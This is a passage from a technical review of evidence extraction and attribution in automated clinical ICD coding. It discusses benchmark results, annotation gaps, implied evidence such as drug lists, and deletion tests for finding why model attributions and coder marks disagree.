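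The researchers got their best results, a token F1 of 0.301, from Google's Gemini 2 Flash, a language model prompted to quote the text in a note that supports a given code. These quotations show which text supports the code, but not how PLM-ICD reached its decision. The score also depends on having information about what the annotators tend to mark. After the researchers added examples from five marked notes to the prompt, Gemini's token F1 for high blood pressure rose from 0.270 to 0.538.

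### Codes without stated evidence

Some codes have no support in the text that the classifier receives. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to look for a passage supporting each of 1,765,371 code assignments in MIMIC-IV. The model found none for 20.6% of them. Hospital coders used the full record, while the researchers had only the discharge summaries, so some of the evidence is probably in notes that MIMIC-IV doesn't include.

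The language model may also have missed some evidence. Li and colleagues' annotators, who worked on 150 MIMIC-IV summaries, found no support for about 8% of the assigned codes. The sample is small, and knowing that a hospital had assigned a code may have made the annotators generous. Still, 20.6% is better read as the share for which one program found no evidence, since the share that actually lacks evidence may be lower.

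Zhang and colleagues used the extracted passages, along with synthetic ones, to train a smaller model that quotes its evidence before giving each code. On MDACE, 74.5% of its quoted evidence overlapped with what the coders had marked, and 54.2% had an intersection over union above 0.5. The model still has access to the whole note, so a deletion test would be needed to show whether a code depends on its quotation.

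Other evidence in a note supports a diagnosis without naming it. *MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) contains 823 pairs of a discharge summary and a code, many of which require inference from this kind of evidence. Medically trained annotators judged that the note supported the code in 352 pairs. For example, one note listed calcium acetate, valganciclovir and furosemide, and the annotators accepted these drugs as evidence of kidney failure. GPT-5 rejected the code because the note didn't mention kidney failure.

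The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had an F1 of 0.62. This is only slightly above the 0.60 that a program would get by always answering "supported", though that program would be wrong about every unsupported code. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by taking the supported pairs from cases in which two earlier language models had wrongly found no support, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary notes. Results also depend on the instructions, since telling GPT-5 to consider implied evidence raised its recall from 0.24 to 0.50.

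The public data release, *MIMIC-IV-Ext-MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026), defines the evidence scores as the share of marked sentences that a system finds, so even a system that returned the whole note would score 100%.

*EarlyDx* (2026) found a similar weakness when models listed diagnoses for emergency patients. Without further training, models found 37% to 65% of the diagnoses whose words appeared in the input. Of the other diagnoses, general models found 9% to 31% and medical models 3% to 6%. A clinician did equally well on both kinds. The paper separates the two kinds by wording, though, so "HTN" would count as implied evidence of hypertension.

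Researchers also disagree about whether coders should make such inferences. Zhang and colleagues describe coding as recording diagnoses that doctors have already documented, not making new ones. By that description, a list of drugs wouldn't justify a code for kidney failure. Furosemide counts as evidence in MedicalBench, but in the example at the start of this section, the same drug, listed under its brand name, lowers precision.

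### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A mismatch between the selected words and the marks can come from the annotation, the model or the attribution method. The annotation is the easiest to check, by reading the selected text. Beckh and colleagues did this for the cases with no overlap and found that about half of the selections had the same meaning as the marked text. Often, the selection was another mention of the same condition.

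The marks can also be incomplete. In MDACE, a coder marked only "in the distant past" as evidence of former smoking and left out the part about smoking. Codes can be missing too. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient who sprained a wrist by hitting a pole while playing tennis. Their model assigned codes for the sprain, the collision and the sport, but the benchmark listed only the sprain, so the other two counted as errors.

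If the selected text doesn't support the code, the next step is to delete it and rerun the classifier. Suppose the method selects "anxiety" for a depression code. If deleting "anxiety" lowers the predicted probability, the model probably uses that word and is relying on a related condition. Choosing a different attribution method to better match the coders' evidence would hide this fault.

If deleting "anxiety" changes nothing but deleting every mention of "depression" lowers the probability, the problem is more likely to be the attribution method. If neither deletion has much effect, the evidence may be redundant, and deleting both together would test this. It is best to start with codes that the model predicted, because the words selected for a code it missed can't be reasons for assigning that code. Beckh and colleagues' overlap figures include missed codes, which make up about 36% of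 the cases.

A good match between the list and the coders' evidence needs checking too. The 133 passages marked for high blood pressure in MDACE use only eight different wordings, such as "hypertension" and "HTN". So a plain text search for those eight strings is a useful control, as it is with physicians' ratings.
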